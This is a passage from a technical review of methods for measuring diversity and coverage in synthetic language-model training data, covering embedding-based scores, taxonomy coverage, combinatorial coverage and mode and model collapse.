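Adding the abstracts to the news lowered Graph Entropy slightly. Its maximum for 1,000 items is 1,000 × ln 999, or about 6,907, and news alone already scored 99.9% of that. The other two measures ranked all four mixtures in the expected order, although mean pairwise distance did worse than Graph Entropy on EmbDivBench. This was only one test, and a fairly easy one because the sources differ so much. It still suggests that a team using Graph Entropy should check a second measure and estimate how much both vary by chance.

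One of the nine language researchers who tried the package complained that the documentation gave little help in deciding whether a difference between scores was meaningful. Su and colleagues added a section on interpreting scores, but a general threshold for a meaningful difference seems unlikely, since scores depend on the measure, the sample size and the embedding model.

### The embedding model changes the result

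EmbDivBench's main text results use MiniLM, a small embedding model trained to place sentences with similar meanings close together. EmbDivBench also repeats the test with two much larger models, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and E5-mistral-7b. The order of the four families stayed the same, but individual measures' scores changed considerably. On disparity, Graph Entropy scored 0.80 with MiniLM and 0.50 with Qwen3. EmbDivBench recommends MST Dispersion for disparity because it averaged 0.70 over the three models, compared with 0.61 for Graph Entropy. Mean pairwise distance was weak on variety and balance with MiniLM, reasonable on both with Qwen3, and good only on balance with E5.

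A model trained to represent writing style could not detect differences in topic, as expected. The choice of embedding also mattered when Su and colleagues compared about 800 human essays with a similar number by language models on the same subjects. The Vendi Scores were 89.0 for people and 83.8 for the models with embeddings of meaning, but 3.3 and 1.57 with embeddings of style. Using only embeddings of meaning would therefore miss most of the difference.

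How well a measure detects diversity also depends on the similarity function. In *Measuring Dataset Diversity from a Geometric Perspective* (2026), switching from cosine similarity to a Gaussian function made the competing measures much worse at predicting the diversity of sets of generated responses, with the largest decline for DCScore.

### Tests against temperature and human judgement

Researchers have more often validated measures with sampling temperature, a setting that makes a language model more likely to choose improbable words when raised. Tevet and Berant (2021) used this approach, but also asked crowd workers to write sets of responses with more or less diversity, and collected human ratings. They found that measures based on word overlap reflected differences in form better than differences in content.

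Zhu, Zhang and colleagues validated DCScore in a similar way. They used two Llama 2 models to generate data for text classification and story completion at 21 temperatures between 0.2 and 1.2. The rank correlation between DCScore and temperature was at least 0.978 in all eight combinations of model, task and prompt.

This is weak evidence that DCScore measures variety of content, because simpler measures did almost as well. The lowest correlation was 0.982 for the Vendi Score and 0.970 for Distinct-n, which measures only how many word sequences are distinct. Raising the temperature changes wording as well as content, so a measure can pass the test by detecting either. Cluster Inertia failed in one of the eight combinations, with a correlation of −0.11.

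Three people also compared pairs of datasets. Their rankings correlated more strongly with temperature (0.92 to 0.98) than with DCScore (0.79 to 0.90). When many outputs began with the same text, the people tended to ignore it and compare the rest, whereas the shared text affected DCScore. With GPT-4 as the judge, the correlations with DCScore ranged from 0.61 to 0.91. Very small values of τ lowered the correlation with temperature and sometimes made it negative.

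Human ratings can also partly reflect repetition. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) propose *PLDiv*, a measure equal to a quarter of the sum of the squared link lengths in the network that MST Dispersion uses. They tested it on Tevet and Berant's data, where each set contains ten responses to the same context. In the story task, 58.1% of the sets contained exact copies, and human ratings closely followed the number of unique responses. Copies don't change PLDiv, so it agreed less well with human ratings on that task. It agreed better after Ba and colleagues removed the copies.

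Duplicates can also be misleading when they are chosen at random. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues added up to 6,000 randomly chosen copies to three synthetic datasets, and neither DCScore nor the Vendi Score changed noticeably. They describe this as robustness, but the Vendi Score held steady mostly because random copying leaves the proportions of the data about the same. *SynAE* reports that the Vendi Score fell when copies of a single item filled a growing share of a dataset.

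On one of the three datasets, DCScore gave 5,937 effective items and the Vendi Score gave 11.3. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the Vendi Score underestimates diversity, but there is no known true number to compare it with.

### Why training results are a different test

Some researchers validate a diversity measure by checking whether models trained on higher-scoring data perform better. This test suits scores meant to predict performance, such as NovelSum and G-Vendi. But performance can improve for reasons other than diversity, as with the dataset claims that Zhao and colleagues reviewed.

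In the DCScore experiments, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues trained text classifiers on data generated at three temperatures from prompts with either no examples (zero-shot) or a few (few-shot).

| Data | DCScore at 0.2, 0.7 and 1.2 | Accuracy at 0.2, 0.7 and 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 482, 1,745, 2,082 | 89.1%, 89.7%, 90.4% |
| Few-shot | 1,376, 1,958, 2,048 | 70.1%, 73.2%, 73.4% |

Within each row, accuracy rises with DCScore. At temperature 0.2, however, the few-shot data has almost three times the DCScore of the data in the other row but gives an accuracy 19 points lower. The few-shot data may have been more diverse and worse for other reasons, so these accuracies don't show whether DCScore measured diversity correctly.

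### Planting a gap in real data

A more direct check is to make a known change to the data and see whether the score moves as it should. *SynAE* includes an example with 225 conversations in which users ask for tourist attractions. For half of the attraction types, the researchers removed 90% of the conversations. The combined diversity score fell from 0.72 to 0.48.

The combined score moved in the right direction, but the test was fairly easy. One part of the score uses labels for attraction type, the attribute the researchers had changed. The reduced dataset was also smaller, which by itself tends to lower the Vendi Score. A stricter test would keep the dataset size fixed and use no labels in the score.

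Ba and colleagues tested how diversity measures respond to near-duplicates when the dataset size stays fixed. They took 400 instructions from Dolly, an instruction dataset released by Databricks, and replaced between 10% and 75% of them with close neighbours of the ones they kept. PLDiv correlated most strongly with the share of original instructions left, ahead of the Vendi Score, DCScore and several word-based measures. This isn't very surprising, since PLDiv depends on short links between neighbours and the replacements made those links shorter.

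Their other test used 90 maths problems, each with two correct solutions. GPT-5.6 paraphrased the steps of one solution, and these paraphrases gradually replaced the steps of the other. Once all the steps were replaced, the Vendi Score had fallen by 4.2%, the basic version of PLDiv by 9.0% and DCScore by only 0.7%. The share of distinct words rose by 0.5%, although the two solutions now had the same content. A version of PLDiv that detects loops fell by 59.5%, but it may be less useful for ordinary instructions, because two different solutions form a loop when they share a start and an end.

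A team could run a similar check on a few thousand instructions labelled by kind:

1. Draw ten random samples of 1,000 instructions and score each one. The spread of the scores shows how much they vary by chance.
2. Remove one kind of request completely, draw ten new samples of 1,000 from the rest and score them. The scores should fall by clearly more than the chance variation.
3. Go back to the original samples and replace 10%, 25% and then 50% of the items with paraphrases of items that remain. The score should fall at each step.
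4. Repeat the check with another embedding model, and remove rare kinds as well as common ones.

Someone should also read the altered data, because a diversity score can rise even when the data gets worse. *SynAE* masked random words in conversations and had a language model fill them in. As it masked more words, the diversity scores rose and similarity to the real data fell.

The loss of a rare kind of request is the hardest change to detect, because most diversity scores give rare kinds little weight. Suppose reports of fraud make up 1% of a bank's data and 19 other kinds of request split the rest equally, with a similarity of 1 within each kind and 0 between kinds. Removing the fraud reports lowers the Vendi Score by 2.6% and mean pairwise distance by 0.1%. Real embeddings are much noisier, so both changes may be undetectable. The bank would do better to label the requests and count the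 fraud reports.

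## How can gaps be found when the space is listed in advance?

The bank could count its fraud reports only because somebody had put fraud on a list. Diversity scores and accumulation curves can't show what is missing from the target space, because they use only the items in the dataset. To find the gaps, a developer needs an independent list of what the data should contain or an independent set of reference requests. With a list, the developer can calculate target coverage directly, but the names of the empty categories are often more useful than the score because they show what to generate next. The main options are taxonomies, tags, combinations of factors and samples of real requests, though some researchers list features inside a model instead.

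### How Simula builds and uses a taxonomy

Simula, a system Davidson and colleagues at Google and EPFL published in March 2026, has a model write the list. It starts from a short description, such as "a dataset of stories about cats", and builds taxonomies, which are trees of increasingly specific categories.

1. A model proposes factors, the main ways in which items can differ. For cat stories, these might be the type of cat, the story format and the audience. A model or a person accepts or rejects each one.
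2. The model expands each factor into a tree, one level at a time. It receives a node with its ancestors and siblings and proposes children for it several times over, since repeated attempts produce more of the unusual ones.
3. In a separate call, the model acts as a critic. It adds, removes, merges or edits children to make the set more complete and specific.
4. After each level, the model can write a plan for the next, which keeps the branches equally detailed.

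To generate an item, Simula draws a combination of nodes, such as house cat, poem and travel enthusiast, and turns it into a specific prompt, such as a request for a haiku about a house cat's adventure. Simula also makes some prompts harder. A critic then checks that the output meets the requirements. If the task has a correct answer, the critic checks separately whether the answer is right and whether it is wrong, because models tend to agree with whatever a question suggests.

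To measure coverage, a model reads the full taxonomy and assigns each item to the most relevant node. Level-ratio coverage is the share of nodes at a given level that have at least one item. If a taxonomy has four groups of cat and 40 breeds, and the data includes three groups and 12 breeds, coverage is 75% at the group level and 30% at the breed level.

Davidson and colleagues calculated these scores on samples of 1,000 items, although each full synthetic dataset had 512,000. A sample of 1,000 can't cover every node in a level that has several thousand, so the scores are useful for comparing datasets at equal sample size but don't measure the coverage of the full datasets.

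### How complete the trees are

Davidson and colleagues compared Simula's trees with six taxonomies by human experts. Completeness is the share of valid expert nodes that have an equivalent in the model's tree.

| Expert taxonomy | Simula | Expansion without the critic process |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical elements | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| Minerals | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Animal classes | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Average of these three | 0.74 | 0.52 |
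| Risks of language models | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| Harmful online content | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Logical fallacies | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Average of these three | 0.78 | 0.50 |

Repeated proposals and criticism help, but the trees still lacked about a quarter of the expert nodes on average, and more than half of those for animals. A dataset could score 100% by filling every node of the animal tree and still contain nothing about the missing classes. Only 34% of the mineral tree's nodes were valid and not redundant, so a low score against it might not indicate a real gap.

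For the three topics that are more subjective (risks, harms and fallacies), Simula added an average of 94 relevant new nodes for every 100 valid expert ones. This suggests that expert lists have gaps too. However, models from the same family both wrote and judged the trees, and Davidson and colleagues recommend repeating the test with separate models.

### Whether real data covers less

Measured by embedding distance, Simula's data was not consistently more diverse than real data. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) likewise found that users drawn at random from the WildChat conversations were not always more diverse than users in synthetic datasets. But Simula's data almost always covered more of the taxonomy than real data did, and Davidson and colleagues infer from this that real data misses large parts of each domain. This inference assumes that their taxonomies are comprehensive.

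That inference seems too strong, because the same trees guided both generation and scoring. This overlap probably isn't the whole explanation, since the comparison included simpler versions of Simula that received only top-level nodes. But the same model family wrote the trees, wrote the items and assigned the items to the trees, so its items may fit the trees better than human-written ones do, even without guidance.

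The assignment step adds to the problem because it places every item at its most relevant node, so a real question about a topic missing from the tree doesn't show up as a gap in the synthetic data. The real data also consisted of benchmarks, such as a set of law exam questions, whose creators may not have intended to cover the whole domain.

A fairer test would score both datasets against a list that neither the generator nor its trees had used. One of the benchmarks, CTI-RCM, tests how well models classify software flaws using the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue. Counting how many catalogue entries appear in the real and synthetic data would remove much of the circularity. *CoverSynth* (2026), a system that generates test questions for document search, needs a similar check because it reports better coverage of user personas but derived the list itself.

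### What happened when models trained on the data

Training results are less circular, because the test questions come from outside the tree. Davidson and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B on data written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much larger model, with ten runs per setting. The baseline used only top-level nodes. Global diversification used nodes from every level. Local diversification used the same top-level nodes as the baseline, but with varied prompts for each combination, half of them made harder.

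Global diversification alone did not beat the baseline on the law questions, and it gained slightly less from more data on GSM8K (school maths problems). Local diversification alone stopped improving early on one security benchmark and was much weaker on CTI-RCM with 4,000 or 16,000 items. Using both improved results on every dataset, and the full system, which adds the critic, was almost always the best.

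Covering more topics therefore isn't enough if the items on each topic are too similar or too easy. On GSM8K, training on harder items gave 10% higher accuracy than easier ones when the dataset had 64,000 items. But on the law questions, only the easier items produced gains as the dataset grew. Davidson and colleagues suspect the generator is the cause, as it answered only 57% of the real law questions correctly. The critic rejected 61% of the synthetic law questions.

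These results support the full method, but they don't validate level-ratio coverage as a score, because the versions also differed in other ways. The comparison fixed the number of items but not the number of model calls, and the baseline needed as few as one-fifth as many calls per item.

### Tags and Infinity-Instruct-Subject

A taxonomy like Simula's can start from a description of the domain, whereas tags usually come from existing data. *#InsTag* (Lu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) used a model to label instructions by topic and intention, which produced about 6,600 tags. The tags were then used to select 6,000 diverse and complex examples, and models trained on these examples did better than open models trained on considerably larger datasets.

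Du, Zhao and colleagues built a larger version to create Infinity-Instruct-Subject, a dataset of about 1.5 million instructions (*Scaling Towards the Information Boundary of Instructions through Data Synthesizing*, 2026). They started with roughly seven million items from existing datasets. A model tagged each item with the knowledge and skills it required, and a program merged tags with similar meanings, such as "math calculation" and "mathematical calculation". They then removed tags that occurred fewer than 100 times, which left 21,378, and models grouped these under broader domain tags.

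Du and colleagues used the tags to help choose about 1.2 million seed instructions for generating new ones. They kept every instruction with a tag that occurred fewer than 200 times and 30% of those with a tag that occurred 200 to 500 times. They also favoured instructions with more than four tags and those that a base model handled badly. After training a model on the data, they had a stronger model identify the trained model's weaknesses and write instructions to address them.

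This is a sensible way to find thin areas in a large pool, but it can't reveal kinds of request the pool lacks. The frequency cut-off also removes rare kinds from the list. If a valid tag occurs 90 times in seven million items, the system treats it as noise, so nobody will see it as a gap.

Du and colleagues measured coverage without using the tags. They placed 20,000 instructions from each dataset on a two-dimensional t-SNE map, divided the map into 40,000 cells and calculated the entropy of the instructions' distribution over the cells. Infinity-Instruct-Subject scored 5.023 and Magpie, another synthetic dataset, scored 4.978. This means Infinity-Instruct-Subject's effective number of cells was 3% or 5% higher, depending on the base of the logarithm. Because t-SNE distorts distances, such a small difference is very weak evidence of wider coverage. Reporting how many of the 21,378 tags each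 dataset contained would have been more informative.

The training results are stronger. Llama 3 8B trained on the new dataset scored 36.2 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 35.3 on Arena-Hard, two benchmarks in which a model judges the answers. Meta's instruction-tuned version scored 22.9 and 20.6, and the version trained on Magpie scored 22.7 and 14.9. But the new dataset was almost five times the size of Magpie and contained harder instructions, so we can't credit the gain to coverage alone.

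### Combinations of factors

A dataset can contain every listed value and still miss most combinations of those values. Suppose the bank describes requests by three factors (type of problem, language and customer's situation), each with ten possible values. Ten items could cover all 30 values by using problem 1 with language 1 and situation 1, problem 2 with language 2 and situation 2, and so on, but they would include only 10 of the 1,000 possible combinations.

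Each of the three pairs of factors has 10 × 10 = 100 possible value pairs, which makes 300 in total. Each item contains three of these value pairs, and the ten items contain 30, or 10%. The ten items also contain ten of the 1,000 possible triples, or 1%. If fraud appears only in English, the pair of fraud and Polish is missing.

| Well-chosen items | Single values covered | Pairs covered | Triples covered |
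|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Software testers call this combinatorial coverage. Each item in a system with k factors contains "k choose t" combinations of t values, and t-way coverage is the share of all valid combinations of t values that appear at least once. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications* (Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues, 2013) describes ways to measure it for any existing set of tests. In an example from NIST, the US standards institute, a set of spacecraft tests covered every pair of values for 82% of the pairs of variables.

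Testers choose t from experience with failures. In one web server, according to LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing*, a single value caused about 40% of failures, and interactions of three or fewer values accounted for almost 90%. If no fault needs more than t values, covering all t-way combinations is close to exhaustive testing. This reasoning may not carry over to training data. A language model may handle a Polish fraud report after seeing fraud reports in English and other requests in Polish, or it may need many examples of fraud reports in Polish.

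Some evidence comes from other kinds of machine learning. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, used combinatorial coverage to select training sets of handwritten digits, and models trained on them performed robustly. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) uses a version that identifies combinations found in one dataset but not another. The bank could use this to find combinations that occur in its customer log but not in its synthetic data.

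Covering every combination soon becomes unrealistic for instruction data. The 21,378 tags in Infinity-Instruct-Subject form about 228 million pairs. Even if all 1.5 million instructions had five tags each and no pair repeated, they would cover less than 7% of the pairs. Many pairs make no sense, so someone must decide which are valid. Simula avoids illogical mixes by sampling only compatible taxonomies together. However, level-ratio coverage can't detect missing combinations because it counts nodes one at a time.

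The number of examples in each combination also matters. *An Embarrassingly Simple Data Selection Strategy for Million-Scale Multi-Modal Instruction-Tuning* (2025) divides data into a grid of capabilities and styles. Adding examples to a cell raises the score only until the cell holds a set amount of useful material.

### Samples of real requests

A log of real requests can serve as the reference without anyone naming categories. One way to compare it with a dataset is the facility location function, which *Data Diversity Matters for Robust Instruction Tuning* (2023) uses to select instructions. For each reference item v, it finds the most similar item a in the dataset A, then adds up these similarities:

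d(A) = Σᵥ maxₐ sim(a, v)

The total is high if every reference request has a close match, but rare requests have little effect on it. Suppose a log has 99 questions about cards and one fraud report. If the best match has a similarity of 0.9 for each card question but only 0.2 for the fraud report, the total is 89.3. Adding a fraud example that matches the report with a similarity of 0.9 raises the total to 90.0, an increase of less than 1%. In a demonstration in *Submodlib* (2022), a program that chose ten points to maximise this function picked the outlier last. The bank would learn more by listing the reference requests whose best match is poor.

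Precision and recall compare whole distributions. *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs* (2024) defines precision as the share of a model's output range that lies within the reference range, and recall as the share of the reference range that the model reaches. Recall is therefore a form of target coverage, with the reference data as the target.

Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, applied this idea to 24 models that play the part of users. They took 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat and gave each simulator the user's goal from every conversation. A model described how the real and simulated users behaved, including how they made requests and gave feedback. The researchers then grouped the descriptions into 500 clusters and calculated

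Σ P(c) log (P(c)/Q(c))

where P(c) and Q(c) are the shares of real and simulated conversations in cluster c. A behaviour found in 4% of real conversations but only 1% of simulated ones adds about 0.055, using natural logarithms. On coding, GPT-5.4 scored 0.261, compared with 0.025 for a second group of real users. On writing, the figures were 0.482 and 0.016.

The gap is large, and combining simulators that behaved differently made it smaller. Since the simulators received real users' goals, the study measures missing behaviour, not missing topics. The result also depends on comparing descriptions, because the gap looked small for every simulator when Mehri and colleagues compared the raw conversations instead.

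### When the list has the same blind spots

If the same model writes the list and the data, a topic it never produces will be missing from both, and measured coverage can still reach 100%. This is the main objection to model-written taxonomies, and Simula's completeness scores show it is a practical problem.

Other comparisons with experts gave mixed results. *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* (Nakashima, Ishimoto et al., 2026) tested two automated methods against eight taxonomies by software researchers. The methods recovered 77% to 90% of the expert categories, counting similar names as partial matches. However, the methods had access to the data, which makes the task easier than listing a domain from a description. *TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang et al., 2026) gave models the papers cited in 72 survey articles and asked for a taxonomy. The experts' trees averaged 4.86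 levels, and none of 70 model runs reached that depth.

Assigning items to categories is also unreliable. When Nakashima and colleagues had several models label the same items, agreement ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it tended to be lower at deeper levels. A single misplaced item can make an empty node look covered, so someone should read the items in any node that has only one or two.

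The most direct remedy is to have experts write the list, but this takes a lot of time. Nakashima and colleagues cite a team that spent 328 hours building two taxonomies from 687 cases. A faster option is to have experts review a model's tree, starting with the top levels, where one missing branch removes everything below it.

Logs of real use can reveal gaps that neither experts nor models expected. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) compared synthetic questions about a set of university documents with questions from a survey of real users. Nearly half of the real questions needed live data or a refusal, but the synthetic ones always had an answer in the documents because a model had written them from those documents. No list of document topics would have exposed that gap. In *The Coverage Illusion* (2026), over 90% of searches appeared to need help from a language model when tested with synthetic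 queries, compared with 27.8% for real queries. The real queries were shorter and closer to the wording of the articles.

Logs have their own gaps. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that WildChat doesn't represent all ChatGPT users and that heavy users dominate it. A log also leaves out people who gave up on a product and requests that nobody has made yet.

A critic from another model family is easy to add, but it is only partly independent of the generator. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from different companies often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. Fukui (2026), in *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, asked four models from different companies 3,000 yes-or-no questions about writing systems, and all four were wrong on 172 of them. These studies measured wrong answers, not missing categories, but similar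 training data could plausibly cause both. As with a second generator, anything the critic adds is useful evidence of a gap, but its agreement is only weak evidence that the list is complete.

The bank could test its list by drawing 300 recent requests at random and having staff look for any that fit no category. If all of them fit, the bank can be about 95% confident that no more than 1% of its traffic falls outside the list. A type of request that makes up 0.1% of traffic would still have a 74% chance of not appearing in the sample, so the bank should also ask its fraud team about rare requests and search its complaint records for them.

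## How much variety is lost when models write their own data?

One likely reason for gaps in a generated dataset is that language models repeat themselves. A single model may produce a few typical outputs when many others would be valid, which researchers call mode collapse. Different models may also produce similar outputs, so a second generator may repeat much of what the first one wrote. When models are trained on the output of earlier models, they may degrade over successive generations, which is called model collapse.

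Almost all the evidence concerns answers, stories and ideas, so it applies directly to the responses in instruction and preference data but only by analogy to the instructions. The analogy is probably good, because "write a new task" is also an open-ended request, and a generator with a fixed prompt receives it thousands of times. A pipeline that changes the examples or source documents on each call, as Self-Instruct does, should repeat itself less.

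### Repetition within one model

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests from WildChat conversations. They averaged the cosine similarity between the embeddings of responses to the same request. For the 25 models in their main results, the average exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases, while randomly paired responses scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

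Comparing same-request responses with random pairs makes the repetition look worse than it is, because two responses to one request share a topic, a language and usually a format, even if their ideas differ. Jiang and colleagues describe the random pairs as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measured the similarity of responses that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified different ideas. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61.2% of all same-request pairs exceeded 0.8, two to three times as many, so shared topic, language and format don't explain all of the similarity.

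Schaeffer and colleagues measured variety by counting ideas. They collected 2,150 responses containing metaphors for time from 43 of Jiang and colleagues' models, and had a model label what each metaphor compared time to. A river appeared in 90.2% of the responses, and a thief, the next most common comparison, appeared in 4.5%. Time is an unusually repetitive topic, though, since individual models varied less on it than on any of the other 11 topics in a separate test.

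In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) generated 44,782 stories in four languages with 20 models. Their main measure is the chance that two random characters from one model's stories share a name (Simpson's index, corrected for sample size). With an ordinary prompt, it averaged 7.3%, which is what 14 equally common names would give. For Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite it was 18.8%, equivalent to about five names. Leo made up 16.6% of the characters in the French stories but only 0.7% of births in the French register.

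*Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (Azad and Baten, 2026) has the closest comparison with people. Azad and Baten gave three models creative tasks that people had done without AI, then divided the models' average embedding distance by the people's. The ratio was below 1 for all nine combinations of model and task, meaning the models' responses were less varied by this measure. GPT-5.4's smartphone slogans had the lowest ratio, 0.18.

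Azad and Baten also grouped ideas for unusual uses of everyday objects by concept. A random pair of Claude Sonnet 4.5's ideas expressed different uses 72% as often as a random pair of human ideas. This is a ratio of Gini–Simpson indices, which makes large differences in variety look small. Since the human index can't exceed 100%, Claude's ideas had at most the variety of about 3.5 equally common uses per object.

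### Agreement between models

Jiang and colleagues report an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82 between responses from different models. Schaeffer and colleagues found about the same similarity as the lower end for different ideas, so shared topic and format could account for much of it. Some of the overlap is harder to explain this way. Jiang and colleagues pooled 1,250 responses to each request, and the 50 most similar came from about eight of the 25 models. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that they would come from one model if the models were completely distinct and from about 22 if they were interchangeable.

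*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) avoids embeddings by asking models for single words. The third version, from October 2026, gave 105 models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree", with eight runs of each. In 28 of the 96 categories, one word made up at least 80% of the answers. Oak made up 95% of the trees. When asked simply to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. Oak still led with 95% when Parikh removed the instruction to answer in one word, so that instruction doesn't seem to cause the repetition.

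Pooling eight runs per model mixes repetition within each model with agreement between models, so Parikh also gave each model one vote, for its most frequent answer. In the 14 categories with full human data, the top answer took 75% of the models' votes and 34% of people's. The effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people. The gap is large, but the comparison is rough because the human answers came from US students around 2004, who listed several examples each.

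When models don't give the most common answer, they tend to give the same alternative. For example, when they named a condiment other than ketchup, it was mustard 91% of the time. A team that adds a second generator or forbids the most common output may therefore gain less variety than it expects.

### Testing the proposed causes

The usual suspects are raters who like typical text, the mathematics of preference training, the chat format and the pretraining data.

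The paper that introduced Verbalized Sampling in 2025 blames the raters. According to Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, it found that annotators tend to favour responses that a base model considers more likely, even when the responses are equally correct. A base model is one that has had only pretraining. Preference training usually rewards good responses and penalises movement away from the starting model, and the ideal result is

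π*(y) ∝ π(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

where π(y) is the starting model's probability of response y, r(y) is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose several responses are equally good, but raters give a bonus of α × ln π(y) for typical text. The formula then becomes π*(y) ∝ π(y)^(1 + α/β). If α equals β, training squares the probabilities. Three answers that started at 60%, 30% and 10% end at 78%, 20% and 2%, and the effective number of answers at order 2 falls from 2.2 to 1.5. More preference data wouldn't help, because the bias is in the preferences.

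If this were the main cause, most of the repetition should appear during preference training. Parikh tested this with open models whose developers released a checkpoint after each training stage. The table gives the results for OLMo 3.1 32B. Supervised fine-tuning here means instruction tuning, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on preference pairs.

| Stage | Answers matching the 105 models' top answer | Entropy of answers | "Serendipity" when asked to pick a word |
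|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 23% | 3.19 | 0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54% | 1.35 | 14% |
| DPO | 58% | 1.15 | 7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 57% | 1.09 | 2% |

Most of the change came before any preference training. The change at the first step is somewhat exaggerated because a base model often fails to answer at all, but the two other model series with intermediate checkpoints showed the same pattern.

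Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, found the same on the 100 *Artificial Hivemind* requests. Responses from four models were already highly similar after supervised fine-tuning, and later stages increased the similarity only slightly. By contrast, Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite work by Liu that found fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it, leaving 40% to 79% of TruthfulQA questions with a single cluster of answers. However, TruthfulQA tests factual accuracy, so giving the same answer repeatedly may not be a fault. Skobelev and colleagues cite another study in which the stage that lost the most diversity varied between model families.

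Fine-tuning could create the repetition or bring out preferences that the base model already has. To separate these, Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 8B base model on 950 ordinary examples and 30 metaphors about unrelated subjects. Asked about time, nostalgia, doubt and language, the model still had a favourite comparison for each, although none of these had appeared in training. They then added one metaphor per topic:

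- If it used the model's existing favourite, that comparison rose to between 48% and 92% of outputs.
- If it used the sixth most common comparison, that comparison reached only 1% to 12%.
- If it used an implausible food, such as time as a sandwich, the model didn't pick it up.

Fortier and colleagues also tested base models without any fine-tuning. A plain prompt for a metaphor about time gave varied results. When the prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help", Llama's metaphor was a river 87% of the time, while OLMo 3 and Qwen3 produced a thief 85% and 76% of the time. The chat format therefore seems to trigger a tendency to repeat more than it creates one. They also cite a study in which structured templates alone reduced diversity.

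Parikh's results support the same account. When base models ranked about six common answers per category, they put the 105 models' top answer first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. Fine-tuning did not raise that share. Word frequency doesn't explain the ranking, since the top answer had the highest word frequency of the models' answers in only 14 of the 96 categories.

Fortier and colleagues overstate their case when they conclude that fine-tuning can amplify convergence but can't introduce it. In their own experiment, the model learned an implausible metaphor after five to seven copies. The OLMo base model never produced "serendipity" in 199 attempts, and fine-tuning made it the top answer. Parikh found the word in 395 of 2.15 million fine-tuning examples. In the tool-use examples, a synthetic random-word tool returned it more often than any other word. This is only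 a correlation, but it suggests how a pattern in generated data could pass to the next model.

Most likely, pretraining gives the model a ranking of typical answers, supervised fine-tuning makes it stick to that ranking, and preference training sometimes narrows the range of answers further. Raters' tastes could also influence the model during supervised fine-tuning, earlier than the stage-by-stage results suggest, because many fine-tuning datasets contain answers from models that have already had preference training.

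### Quality and the right amount of variety

Varied outputs are useful only if they are good enough to keep. Fortier and colleagues cite a study by Shypula and others in which preference-tuned models could outperform base and fine-tuned models when quality was taken into account. Target coverage also depends on quality, because a target is covered only if it has an adequate example. For example, a base model that writes 60 distinct requests, 15 of them usable, contributes less than a tuned model that writes 30, 25 of them usable.

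Adding variety can also move a model further from the target. Skobelev and colleagues divide the chance that two of a model's responses match by the chance that two human responses match. A ratio above 1 means too little variety, and a ratio below 1 means too much. They tested four small models on questions from three large opinion surveys and compared the answers with those of real respondents from the same demographic group. Three of the models started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After about 3,000 human examples, all four models were within 10% of the correct value of 1 on every survey.

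On programming problems, the two Qwen models started out with too much variety in program structure and the two Gemma models with too little. Fine-tuning on human solutions moved all four towards 1. Small datasets can do harm, however. The one model that began with nearly the right variety on the surveys peaked at 2.22 early in training before recovering.

Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the difference between the two matching probabilities is at most √KL, where KL measures how far the model's distribution is from the human one. The guarantee is weak for varied data. If people make 100 kinds of request equally often and KL is 0.01, the model's effective number could still be as low as nine under this bound.

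These results suggest that mode collapse is easier to correct than Fortier and colleagues imply, provided that a developer has a few thousand real examples. The bank could fine-tune its generator on customer requests, although the experiments covered survey answers and programs, not customer requests. Even a matching ratio of 1 wouldn't prove that the generator writes the right requests.

### Training on generated text repeatedly

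The best-known early work on model collapse is a 2024 *Nature* paper by Shumailov and others, who trained successive models on their predecessors' output. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), rare events in the original data vanished and the models' behaviour narrowed. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) cites another 2024 study, of language models, in which the variety of words, grammar and meaning fell over the generations.

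*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists three sources of error that accumulate: a finite sample misses part of the distribution, the model can't represent the distribution exactly, and training doesn't find the best fit. As an example of the first, a kind of request that makes up 0.1% of a generator's output has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000. If it is absent and the next generator learns only from that sample, the new generator will probably stop producing such requests.

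Much of the later dispute is about whether synthetic data replaces real data or accumulates beside it. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is inevitable for Gaussian data under replacement, and argues that keeping even 1% real data changes this outcome. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) describes earlier work on image models in which only loops that retained enough human data avoided collapse. *Context Collapse*, however, cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving.

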